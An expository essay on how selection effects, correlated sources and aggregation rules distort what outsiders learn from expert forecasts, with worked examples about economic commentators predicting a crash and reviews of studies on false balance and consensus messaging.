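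The odds of theism are 70 to 30 among the specialists and 16 to 84 among all respondents. By the visibility formula, if studying religion changed nobody's mind, theists would have to be about 12 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in it. In that case, an outsider could learn nothing from the 70% about whether God exists. But perhaps some specialists came to believe because of the arguments they studied, and then an outsider could learn something from it. To find out whether specialists' beliefs changed, a researcher would have to survey the same philosophers before and after they specialised.

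According to the essay, this can happen even if experts are unbiased, as long as they come across different evidence early on and a field looks more worth entering to people who already accept its premises. One commenter objected that perfectly rational people with the same starting assumptions should end up agreeing. The essay's author answered that they would have to share every belief faster than they formed new ones. Another commenter thought string theory was a poor example, because physicists reliably reach a consensus once good evidence arrives. That limits the argument and suggests that selection does the most damage in fields where good evidence is slow to come.

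Economic commentary is probably one of those. Suppose ten more commentators had expected a crash but had given up journalism to sell gold. If they had stayed, 13 of 110 commentators (12%) would be predicting a crash, without anyone changing their mind.

Commentators also share sources. Suppose one commentator's independent opinion doubles the odds of whatever it supports. If all 100 judged independently, the three crash forecasts would cancel three of the others and leave 94 doublings, or evidence of about 2 × 10²⁸ to 1 against a crash, which is more certainty than anyone should have in economics. If instead the 97 took their views from five official forecasts and added nothing of their own, while the three dissenters worked alone, there would be five doublings against three, and the evidence against a crash would be only 4 to 1. If the three dissenters had also all copied one newsletter,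 it would be 16 to 1.

Real commentators do something in between, copying a little and thinking a little. For numerical forecasts, we can measure the overlap by the correlation ρ (rho) between any two forecasters' errors. If each error has variance σ², the average of n forecasts has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent forecasts that the group is worth:

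m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | What 97 forecasters are worth | What 1,000 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A correlation of only 0.2 effectively reduces the 97 forecasters to about five. Adding another 903 hardly helps, since m can never exceed 1/ρ.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found that shared knowledge misled a real panel. They asked art professionals and laypeople to put 90 artworks into price bands. Most people know that few artworks are worth over $30,000, so they lean towards a low price when they don't recognise a piece. That is sensible for each person, but a vote counts the same fact once for every voter. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing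 it above $30,000, but the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time.

A majority that relies on shared sources can still be right, even though its size counts for less. Five official forecasts may rest on far better data than three people working alone have. The base rate also matters. If crashes happen in 3% of years, evidence that favors no crash by 4 to 1 lowers the probability of a crash to 0.8%. Even an outsider who discounts the agreement among the 97 should expect no crash.

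### How many dissenters to expect

Some of the 97 may not have used a source at all. If crashes come in 3% of years, a commentator who says "no crash" every January without looking at any data will be right 97% of the time. Despite that record, the commentator's opinion doesn't help in judging a particular year. It would be the same whether or not a crash was coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* is about rules like this commentator's.

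Suppose 90 of the hundred work this way, and the other ten look at the evidence. Each of the ten has a 60% chance of predicting a crash if one is coming and a 10% chance if not, independently of the others. In a quiet year about one commentator in the hundred will dissent, and before a crash about six will. The majority will say "no crash" either way, so it can't warn anyone. The number of dissenters can:

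| Commentators who predict a crash | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| 3 | 2% |
| 6 | 98% |

A lone dissenter in this group is reassuring, because nine people who looked at the evidence weren't alarmed. Six dissenters are a reason to sell shares, even though 94% of commentators disagree with them. The figures would be much less dramatic if the ten read each other's work, since six people who got the same worry from each other would count as only one or two independent dissenters.

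Outsiders have trouble knowing that one dissenter is normal but six are unusual. Members of the group may know this, and there is a way to ask them.

### Answers that are more popular than people predicted

Prelec and colleagues call their method *surprisingly popular*. It works like this:

1. Ask everyone in a group for their answer to a question.
2. Ask them what percentage of the others will give each answer.
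3. Average these predictions.
4. Choose the answer whose real share is higher than its average predicted share.

One of their questions was whether Seattle is the capital of Washington state. In the group, 68% said yes, but the average prediction was that 89% would. "No" got 32% of the votes against a predicted 11%, so the method's answer is "no", which is correct because the capital is Olympia. People who thought it was Seattle expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who knew it was Olympia also knew that most people didn't.

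To explain why this should work in general, Prelec and colleagues imagine a question to which 60% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% would say yes if it were yes. The majority says yes in both cases. People know these two figures but not which case they are in, so they predict that the share saying yes will be somewhere between 60% and 90%. If the true answer is no, the real share is 60%, which is below the average prediction, so the method picks "no". If the true answer is yes, the real share is 90%, which is above the average prediction, so the method picks "yes". The method picks the answer with more support than people predicted, even if most people chose the other one.

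Weighting votes by confidence isn't a substitute, because on a similar question about Philadelphia, people who were right and people who were wrong were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that two questions with opposite answers can produce the same votes and confidence, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can always be right.

They tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and skin lesions, which dermatologists had to classify as benign or malignant. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On art prices, the method classified a work as expensive once about a quarter of the panel did, which offset some of the panel's caution.

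Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026), in *SP-Rank*, extended the idea to rankings. They asked 1,152 people to rank countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price, and to predict how others would rank them. When people ranked four items at a time, a standard voting rule that counts head-to-head wins produced a ranking that correlated at only 0.13 with the true one. Adding the predictions raised the correlation to 0.54.

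All these questions already had answers that somebody in the group could have known, whereas nobody knows next year's unemployment rate. In *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) tried the method on all 256 regular-season games of American professional football in 2017–18. With only the people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, it picked 174 winners and did better than 87 of the 94 media experts in the comparison. A simple majority vote among the same people picked 172.5, counting ties as half, so nearly all the success came from choosing knowledgeable people. The researchers settled on that group after seeing the data, and the method did much worse with everyone included.

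In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) followed with three preregistered studies. They used a quiz to identify knowledgeable people and compared the results with those of FiveThirtyEight, a website that makes statistical forecasts.

| Events | Who predicted | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
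|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All the students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| 216 football games | Top fifth on the quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 election races | Everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 110 election races | Those with perfect quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method beat the majority in each knowledgeable group, but by only 2.5 football games, 3.5 elections and 6.5 basketball games. FiveThirtyEight beat the method every time. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, which seems fair. The extra games would be useful to a bettor, but they don't show that a minority of forecasters often knows something the rest have missed.

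A related method gives extra weight to people who know their view is unusual. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, asked people how probable a statement was and what they thought the average answer would be, then weighted each person by the gap between the two. Someone who says 90% and expects an average of 50% counts four times as much as someone who says 60% and expects the same average. On 500 school science statements, this scored 6.2 points out of 100 better than a simple average, after the researchers had made both sets of forecasts more extreme in the same way. Most of the gain came on the harder statements. The method assumes that a person whose view is far from common opinion has probably learned something. That is usually true in school science, but in economic commentary cranks also know that hardly anyone agrees with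 them, and the method has no way to separate them from experts.

These methods would also struggle with our hundred commentators because the margin is so small. In the Seattle question, the gap between real and predicted support was 21 points. With six dissenters in a hundred, a much smaller error in the predictions would reverse the result. If commentators predict on average that 4% of their colleagues expect a crash, the method selects the crash forecast, but if they predict 10%, it selects the majority's forecast. People usually overestimate small groups, so the method would tend to select the majority's forecast even when the dissenters were right. Anyone promoting the crash forecast could also cheat by predicting that almost nobody would share it. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for honest answers, under a scheme that rewards accurate predictions of how others will vote.

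### Forecasts of AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-wrote the review of performance, compared 18 months of forecasts about artificial intelligence with what happened, and found that the unusual forecasters did better. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took between six and 18. In late 2024, the median forecast in a survey of over a thousand AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress that followed, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast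 "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

The result is striking, but it is closer to one test than to dozens, because most of the questions were about how fast the same technology would improve. Anyone who always expected fast progress would have done well on nearly all of them. Company heads also had commercial reasons to be optimistic. And the typical forecast didn't always underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that another group's median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the best result was 40.7%. That group's only large error was on a cybersecurity test, where its forecast was 20 points too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far it hasn't had one.

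## How a forecaster can correct for it

A forecaster can correct for editors' choices about which columns to promote by estimating how many of the hundred commentators expect a crash, then combining their separate forecasts into one probability.

### Undoing the selection

In the visibility formula, the observed odds of a dissenter are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the visibility rates. Dividing by the same ratio recovers the truth:

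true odds = observed odds ÷ visibility ratio

In an average month the outsider came across 1.2 dissenters for every 1.94 orthodox commentators, or odds of 0.62. The dissenters were 20 times as visible, so the true odds are 0.62 ÷ 20, or 0.031, and dissenters' true share is 3%.

The division is easy, but in practice the forecaster doesn't know the ratio, and the same observations give very different answers with ratios other than 20.

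| Assumed visibility ratio | Estimated share of dissenters |
|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 38% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 20 | 3% |
| 50 | 1.2% |

Wetts measured a ratio of roughly 2 for press releases on climate change. A guess of 2 is ten times too low here, but it still gets closer to the truth than making no correction.

A forecaster can estimate the ratio from a question whose answer is already known. Suppose a survey last year reached all 100 commentators and found that four expected interest rates to double. The true odds were 4 to 96, or 0.042. If the forecaster's saved articles from then include 10 writers who held this view and 15 who didn't, the observed odds were 0.67, which makes the ratio 16. Using that ratio for the crash gives 3.7%. This assumes that editors like crash forecasts about as much as alarming interest-rate forecasts.

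One month of reading is too little. The outsider has a 14% chance of seeing no orthodox columns in a month, in which case they can't calculate the odds. Over a year, the outsider can expect to count about 14 dissenters and 23 orthodox commentators, counting each writer once a month.

### Sampling from the full list

A forecaster who has a list of all the commentators can draw names at random and look up what each person last predicted, instead of guessing the ratio. Everyone on the list then has the same visibility rate, so p(x) cancels out.

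But small samples are imprecise. If a share s of a large profession expects a crash, the chance that ten random picks include no dissenters is (1 − s)¹⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit on s at 95% confidence, so if none of the ten dissents, the share could still be as high as 26%. With no dissenters in 30 picks the limit is 9.5%, and getting it down to 5% takes 59 picks. For a list of only a hundred names, the limits are slightly lower, at 24 dissenters after ten picks and eight after 30, because each pick uses up part of the list.

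If three of a hundred experts expect a crash, a random sample of ten will miss all three 73% of the time. If the sample includes one of them, the natural estimate is 10%, more than three times the true share, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%.

Ten picks are still a useful check on the guessed ratio. Suppose the forecaster thinks that ratios of 5, 20 and 50 are equally likely, so the share of dissenters is 11%, 3% or 1.2%, with an average of 5.1%. If ten random picks include no dissenters, the probability that the share is 11% falls from one in three to about one in six, and the average falls to 3.5%.

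The list has to come from somewhere other than the news, because a list of people who have appeared on television as economic commentators reintroduces the selection effect. Looking up published forecasts is also safer than sending out a questionnaire, since the people who reply may differ from those who don't.

### Three ways to combine ten forecasts

A forecaster can't tell how likely a crash is just from knowing that 3% of commentators expect one. Suppose nine commentators put the chance of a crash at 5% and one puts it at 80%.

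- The mean is 12.5%.
- The median, the middle value when the forecasts are in order, is 5%.
- The geometric mean of the odds is 7.5%. To calculate it, convert each forecast to odds, multiply the ten together, take the tenth root and convert back to a probability.

The dissenter contributes 8 of the mean's 12.5 percentage points but doesn't affect the median. The median would be 5% whether the dissenter had said 6% or 100%, and it would still be 5% if three more people had joined them at 80%.

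The right answer depends on why the ten disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which several combining rules are exact, mostly for two forecasts. The mean is right when only one of the forecasts applies and nobody knows which. The paper's example is a question about "Cambridge" that could refer to the English city or the American one. If the claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, the answer is 55%. Similarly, if each of the ten commentators relies on a different theory of the economy, and exactly one theory is right, with each equally likely to be it, the answer is 12.5%.

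The geometric mean of the odds is right when two forecasters have looked at the same evidence. It is also right when they have separate evidence and both double their log-odds, for example by reporting 16 to 1 when they should report 4 to 1.

If forecasters have separate evidence and report it accurately, none of these averages is right, because their evidence should be added together. Two people who start from even odds and independently reach 80% should together reach 94%. That figure comes from multiplying their odds, then dividing by the odds of the base rate, which both forecasts already include. The division makes no difference here because the base rate is even odds. With ten people, the forecaster would divide nine times.

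This rule is very sensitive to the base rate. For our ten forecasts, it gives a 0.5% chance of a crash if the base rate is 10%, 80% if it is 5%, and 99.8% if it is 3%. With a 5% base rate, the nine have found nothing that moves them from it, so only the dissenter has any evidence. With a 3% base rate, each of the nine has found a small reason to worry, and nine independent small reasons are nearly conclusive when combined with the dissenter's large one. Real commentators share far too many sources for anyone to trust that 99.8%.

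Tammet and colleagues also simulated how much growth in wealth, measured in bits, a bettor loses by using the wrong rule for two forecasts. A bettor who loses 0.089 bits on every bet has, after ten bets, 54% of the wealth the right rule would have produced.

| How the two forecasts arise | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one applies, and nobody knows which | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
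| Separate evidence, accurately reported | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Separate evidence, log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

The geometric mean of the odds has the smallest worst-case loss, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know why the forecasters disagree. Checking only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50% would hide these losses, because with two forecasts the three rules always give answers on the same side.

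The median makes most sense when the odd forecast may be a mistake, such as a typing error or a misread question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI system that forecasts each question five times and records a failed run as 50%. If the other four runs give 95%, the failed run lowers the combined forecast by about 9 points with the mean, about 4 with averaged log-odds, and not at all with the median.

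The geometric mean has the opposite weakness. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that it favours the consensus but is sensitive to probabilities near zero. It is also sensitive to probabilities near 100%. If our dissenter said 99.9999% instead of 80%, the geometric mean would rise from 7.5% to 22%, while the mean would rise only to 14.5%. A dissenter who said 100% would have infinite odds and would decide the result alone. Capping every forecast at 99% limits this effect and would bring the combined figure down to 10%.

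None of the rules corrects for selection. If all 97 orthodox commentators say 5% and the three dissenters say 80%, the mean for the whole group is 7.3%. But dissenters make up 38% of the forecasts that reach the outsider, so the mean of the forecasts the outsider sees is 34%. Giving each dissenter's forecast a twentieth of the weight of an orthodox one brings the mean back to 7.3%. The median is 5% with or without this correction, and selection distorts it only when dissenters make up more than half of what the outsider sees.

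### Trimming, and weighting by past accuracy

Trimming means discarding the highest and lowest forecasts before taking the mean. In our example, that leaves eight forecasts of 5%, so the dissenter's forecast doesn't affect the result, just as it doesn't affect the median.

On average, trimming may make little difference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, compares three ways of combining ten AI forecasts per question. The mean had a Brier score of 0.1140, the trimmed mean 0.1142 and the median 0.1138, where lower is better. All three did much better than a single forecast chosen at random from the ten. But these were repeated forecasts by the same system, so they seem less likely than forecasts by human experts to split nine against one.

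The system improved substantially on the mean when its developers added a "supervisor", an AI agent that tries to resolve disagreements between the forecasts. A person can do the same by asking why the dissenter says 80%. The dissenter may have misread the question, in which case the forecaster should drop the 80%, or may have read a bank's accounts that the other nine haven't, in which case those nine should revise their 5%.

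Weighting forecasters by past accuracy is a compromise between dropping the dissenter and giving them an equal vote. A proper scoring rule, applied to all of each person's forecasts, measures that accuracy. If the dissenter gets twice the weight of each colleague, the mean rises from 12.5% to 18.6%. If they get half the weight, it falls to 8.9%.

The best recent evidence on weighting also comes from AI models. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 models that had forecast real events into 16 overlapping groups, so that all the models in a group had answered the same questions. They then paired models that were each less accurate than the best in their group, which gave 1,121 pairs. The combined forecast matched the group's best model in 6% of pairs with equal weights and in 28% with weights learned from other questions. It was at least as good as both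 members of the pair in 66% of cases with equal weights and in 96% with learned weights.

Adding forecasters beyond two helped little. At least one weighted pair matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 12 groups for sets of three and 11 for sets of four or five.

Peng and colleagues could learn good weights because they had at least 500 resolved questions for each group. Someone who forecasts once a year whether there will be a crash would need 500 years to build such a record. For most commentators, equal weights or a small adjustment for past accuracy are therefore the realistic choice.

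When a forecaster has no track record, their written reasoning offers some guidance. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had an AI model score 55,463 explanations from a forecasting tournament for 60 patterns, such as using past data to find a base rate or oversimplifying a complex situation. The combined score correlated at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season, but at only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast. It was better at identifying probable poor forecasters than at picking out the best, and it predicted accuracy less well than the previous year's accuracy did. Human readers were worse judges than the model, and their ratings closely followed the length of the explanation, which had almost nothing to do with accuracy.

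### Making the combined forecast more extreme

Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why and proposes a correction.

One reason is that probabilities stop at 0 and 100%. If the right answer is 99%, a forecaster who errs upwards can be wrong by at most one point, while one who errs downwards can be wrong by dozens. These errors pull the mean towards 50%, but they don't affect the median in the same way because it depends only on how many people err in each direction.

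The other reason affects the median too. Forecasters know that they have seen only part of the evidence, so they sensibly make less extreme forecasts. But if they have seen different parts, the group knows more than any one of them. Suppose ten people start from even odds, and each reaches 60% from separate evidence. Their average is 60%, but multiplying their odds gives 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%.

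The correction raises the odds of the combined forecast to a power a, which is usually greater than 1:

corrected odds = (combined odds)ᵃ

Baron and colleagues tested it on 80 questions about international events, from the first year of a tournament with almost 2,000 forecasters. They grouped the forecasters by how expert they said they were on each question.

| Group and method | Best value of a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
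|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits the explanation. The median needs less correction than the mean, and people who think they know more hold back less. The improvements of 9% to 29% are probably too high, though, because Baron and colleagues chose each value of a to fit the same questions on which they measured the improvement. They also report later cases in which the best a was below 1, presumably because the forecasters were already too extreme.

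For rare events, the correction can move a forecast far in the wrong direction. It pushes forecasts away from 50%, on the assumption that cautious people shade their forecasts towards 50%. But people forecasting a crash are more likely to shade theirs towards the base rate. With a = 2, the formula turns our 7.5% into 0.7%, well below a base rate of 3%, even though all ten forecasters thought a crash more likely than usual. A forecaster can instead push away from the base rate by dividing the combined odds by the base-rate odds, raising the result to the power a, and multiplying by the base-rate odds again. With the same a, that turns 7.5% into 18%.

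Pushing a combined forecast to extremes in either direction is justified only if the forecasters really do have different evidence.

### When neglecting the base rate helps

A group can sometimes combine its forecasts better if its members give the base rate too little weight. In *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, Kong, Wang and Wang (2024) give the example of a patient who sees two doctors about a disease that affects 15% of people. In our version, each doctor runs a separate test that is 80% accurate, and both tests are positive. By Bayes' rule, each doctor should put the chance of disease at 41% from one test alone, but the chance given both tests is 74%.

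The patient hears only the two forecasts and doesn't know the base rate. The table shows what happens if the patient averages the forecasts or multiplies their odds.

| How much weight each doctor gives the base rate | Each doctor's forecast | Average | Odds multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 41% | 41% | 33% |
| Half | 63% | 63% | 74% |
| None | 80% | 80% | 94% |

When both doctors reason correctly, multiplying their odds counts the low base rate twice, so the patient ends up less worried after two positive tests than after one. If each doctor instead gives the base rate half its proper weight, the combined odds count it once and the answer is exactly right. With ten forecasters, each should give it a tenth of its proper weight.

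Kong and colleagues prove a more general version for two experts with independent evidence. They judge a rule for combining forecasts by how much worse it can do, at most, than someone who knows everything both experts know. No rule can get this below 0.0225 if the experts reason perfectly, but one rule gets it almost to zero if both experts give the base rate half the weight they should.

Real people gain much less. In a study with 291 participants, only 12% of answers matched Bayes' rule, and 57% fell outside the range between using the base rate fully and ignoring it. Over the whole sample, a simple average worked best, with an average error of 0.063, compared with 0.009 if all the participants had reasoned perfectly. Neglect helped only when all the answers being combined fell inside the range, and then it lowered the best rule's error only slightly, from 0.0068 to 0.0063.

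A forecaster can get this benefit without encouraging sloppy, biased forecasts by asking each commentator for a likelihood ratio showing how strongly their own evidence points to a crash, and then applying the base rate once.

### How well training works

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that a training module of less than an hour lowered forecasters' Brier scores, which measure forecast error, by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. The study covered four years of tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Mellers et al. (2014) reported that probability training improved forecasts in the same programme, as did working in teams and tracking, which grouped the best forecasters together.

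*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) found a larger effect from about 30 minutes of training. Trained forecasters did 0.56 standard deviations better than a control group that read popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained forecaster would beat about 71% of the control group. The researchers also checked that the trained group hadn't been better beforehand. Animated lessons worked better than static ones.

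Chang and colleagues acknowledge they didn't establish which parts of the training worked. Learning to use base rates is plausibly one of them, since an earlier study that Karvetski and colleagues cite found that comparing a case with similar past cases was among the strongest signs of an accurate forecaster.

All these studies scored predictions of events, so they don't show whether training helps people estimate how many members of a profession disagree with the rest. The closest evidence is from the experiments on selection neglect, where a reminder about the missing numbers removed about two-fifths of the average error. Brundage and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by López-Pérez and colleagues that made the selection process more transparent, and conclude that such interventions generally reduce mistakes.

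## How a commentator can report a dissenter in proportion

A forecaster can correct for selection in private, with a list of names and some arithmetic. A commentator who writes about the hundred has to convey the proportions to readers who will see only one or two quotations and won't do any arithmetic. Journalists usually quote one person from each side, which creates a false balance, and the obvious fix is to also print how many people hold each view. Most of the experiments on this used real experts, so applying them to commentators takes less extrapolation than applying the work on faces and names.

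### Two quotations beside a full count

For the second study in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, the psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) showed 402 Americans one statement each that a panel of leading economists had voted on. (Jonathan Koehler, who studied fund advertisements, is a different researcher.) Everyone saw the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants also read a real comment from one economist on each side, and knew that Koehler had picked one from each.

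| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random panel members hold the same view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

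The last column follows from the other three. Koehler asked people for this probability, a rating of how much the panel agreed, and a guess at how many of 20 more economists would agree, and then combined the answers. On the first two statements, people who had read the comments saw much less agreement than people who had seen only the percentages. On the last two, the comments made little difference. People who had read the comments were also less inclined to say that the economists agreed enough on the first two statements to guide government policy.

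The comments reliably affected the ratings and the probabilities, but not the guesses about 20 further economists, which came closest to plain counting. Koehler's earlier experiments found a similar split. Participants estimated the overall scores of ten films from a tally of good, mixed and bad reviews. Adding the best and the worst review narrowed the gap between good and mediocre films by about 1 point out of 100 in one version, less than half a point in another and nearly 5 in a third, where people had to rate each review before scoring the film. But in that third version, their impression of how much critics agree fell by more than one standard deviation.

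So a printed count seems to help readers judge how many experts hold each view more than it helps them judge whether the experts are at odds. Readers may be partly right to see more conflict after reading comments, because comments show how strongly the minority disagrees, which a count doesn't. People who had just read ten pairs of clashing reviews may also have been answering about those reviews rather than about critics in general.

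Koehler can't say which mechanism is at work. Readers may fail to discount a comment they know he picked for its dissent, as in the experiments on selection neglect. Two opposed comments may also suggest a two-way split and pull judgements towards the middle, or the conflict may make people less sure of everything. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference.

### A sentence about the weight of evidence

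In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2022) found that reading a contrarian's view lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree. This happened whether or not the contrarian was an expert, and even when a mainstream view appeared beside the contrarian's. People who then read a statement about where the weight of evidence lay did not show this drop, and some of their estimates rose.

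The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Koehler compared readers who had a count and two comments with readers who had only the count, so he measured how much the comments still mislead people who have the count. Imundo and Rapp found that the count can more than offset the misleading effect of quoting a dissenter. A commentator who quotes a dissenter should therefore expect the count to help a great deal, but not to make the quotation harmless.

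How a commentator corrects false balance also matters. Koehler cites work in which vague wording, such as calling an expert one of the few who disagree, did not entirely remove the effect. He also cites an experiment by Graham Dixon and colleagues on the discredited link between vaccines and autism, in which numbers did more to offset false balance when they appeared with a photograph of a scientist or a group of scientists. The photograph let readers see members of the majority, as they usually can already see the dissenter.

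### Single cases beside the figures

Journalists also illustrate stories with individual cases, which communication researchers call *exemplars*. *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (Dolf Zillmann and colleagues, 1996) compared several versions of a news report about American family farms. One version featured only failing farms, and another mixed failing and successful farms in their true proportions. Readers of the proportional version estimated most accurately how many farms were failing, and readers of the version with only failures were the least accurate, although the report contained general information that could have corrected them. The errors were still there one or two weeks later.

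A meta-analysis by Bigsby and Bigman, covering 26 studies and 5,480 people, found that messages with exemplars were somewhat more persuasive than messages without them or with only general figures. The effect varies widely, however. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that anecdotes beat statistics when people are emotionally engaged, and that statistics win when the threat is mild, has nothing to do with health or affects someone else. A forecast that readers will lose their savings is a serious and personal threat, so a commentator can't rely on a printed count to outweigh it.

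An example's influence also depends on who the person is. Lefevere, De Swert and Walgrave (2011), in *Effects of Popular Exemplars in Television News*, inserted an invented report about road spending into a real Belgian news broadcast. Passers-by moved viewers' opinions more than a university expert did, and much more than a local politician. The comparison is imperfect because viewers saw three passers-by but only one expert or politician. If the result holds, a dissenting economist should sway readers less than a shopkeeper who is stocking up for the crash.

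Statistics do better in some experiments. *The persuasive effects of statistical evidence in the presence of exemplars* (2000) reports that statistics substantially affected judgements even when presented alongside individual cases. In *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change* (1994), statistics persuaded people more than a story did. Vividly written statistics still had an effect after a week, while the story's effect disappeared within 48 hours. This contradicts Graeber and colleagues, whose participants forgot statistics faster than stories, perhaps because they had to keep several similar statistics apart. Readers may remember a single vivid count in an article but forget it if it is one of six.

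### What Czech doctors thought

*Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) is the best field test of giving people the true count. In February 2021, Bartoš and colleagues surveyed Czech doctors through the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country must join. Of the 9,650 who replied, 89% trusted the approved vaccines, 9% didn't know and 2% did not trust them. Ninety per cent had been vaccinated or meant to be.

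In March, Bartoš and colleagues asked 2,101 adults, broadly representative of the country, to guess these figures. On average, people guessed that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines, and the most common guess was 50%. Nearly nine in ten guessed too low.

Only 24% of the doctors who received the survey answered it, so the count may have its own selection effect. But by the visibility formula, the public's figure of 61% would be right only if doctors who trusted the vaccines were five times as likely to reply as the others. That is very unlikely, since 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated.

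The public's error is less certain evidence of misleading news coverage. Bartoš and colleagues suspect false balance but did not test for it. People also hedge when they estimate percentages. Marghetis and colleagues plotted the hedging of four individuals, who would have answered between 66% and 84% even if they had known the true figure, assuming they started from a prior of 50%. The public's actual average is only a little below that range. Many of those who said 50% may have meant only that they didn't know.

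Bartoš and colleagues then showed a random half of the sample three charts of the doctors' answers and followed everyone for nine months. At the start only 9% of the sample had been vaccinated, mostly because vaccines were scarce. From July, when any adult could get a vaccine, people who had seen the charts were about 4 percentage points more likely to be vaccinated, and the gap lasted until the study ended in November. In those months 70–75% of the other group were vaccinated, so the charts cut the number of unvaccinated people by roughly a seventh.

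The size of the effect is uncertain. Bartoš and colleagues' preregistered analysis gave 3.5 points, and one that also adjusted for chance initial differences between the groups gave 4.4. Going by their p-values, effects from under 1 point to about 7 are compatible with the data. The self-reported vaccinations seem to be real. A separate survey by another agency and official vaccination certificates both supported people's answers, and the charts did not make people any less able or willing to prove they were vaccinated.

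How the charts worked is less clear. Two weeks later, people who had seen them estimated doctors' trust only 5 points higher than people who hadn't, a difference of less than a fifth of the gap to the true figure. It would be odd if such a small change in belief had by itself raised vaccination by 4 points. Perhaps people made up their minds on the day they saw the charts and then forgot the number. One of the charts also showed that 95% of the doctors would recommend the vaccine to their patients, and people may have taken that as advice.

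### Doubts about whether a consensus changes minds

Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, tried something similar in Poland and got a different result. In a first survey, people who thought that more scientists considered the vaccines safe were far more favourable to vaccination themselves. In two experiments, they then told some participants that 97% of medical scientists considered the vaccines safe. In the first experiment, this raised estimates of the consensus by about 9 points, and by about 6 a week later. But it had no consistent effect on worry about vaccines, belief in them or support for vaccination policies, and in the second experiment they found no effect on intentions to get vaccinated either.

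The Polish experiments are weaker counter-evidence than they look, mainly because of timing. Most of the Czech participants heard about the doctors before they could get a vaccine. The Polish ones took part in December 2021 and June 2022, months after vaccines had become available to anyone who wanted one. In the second experiment, unvaccinated participants rated their intention to get vaccinated at about 1.6 on average, on a scale where 1 meant "definitely not". A single sentence about unnamed scientists is also a weaker message than three charts from the country's own doctors.

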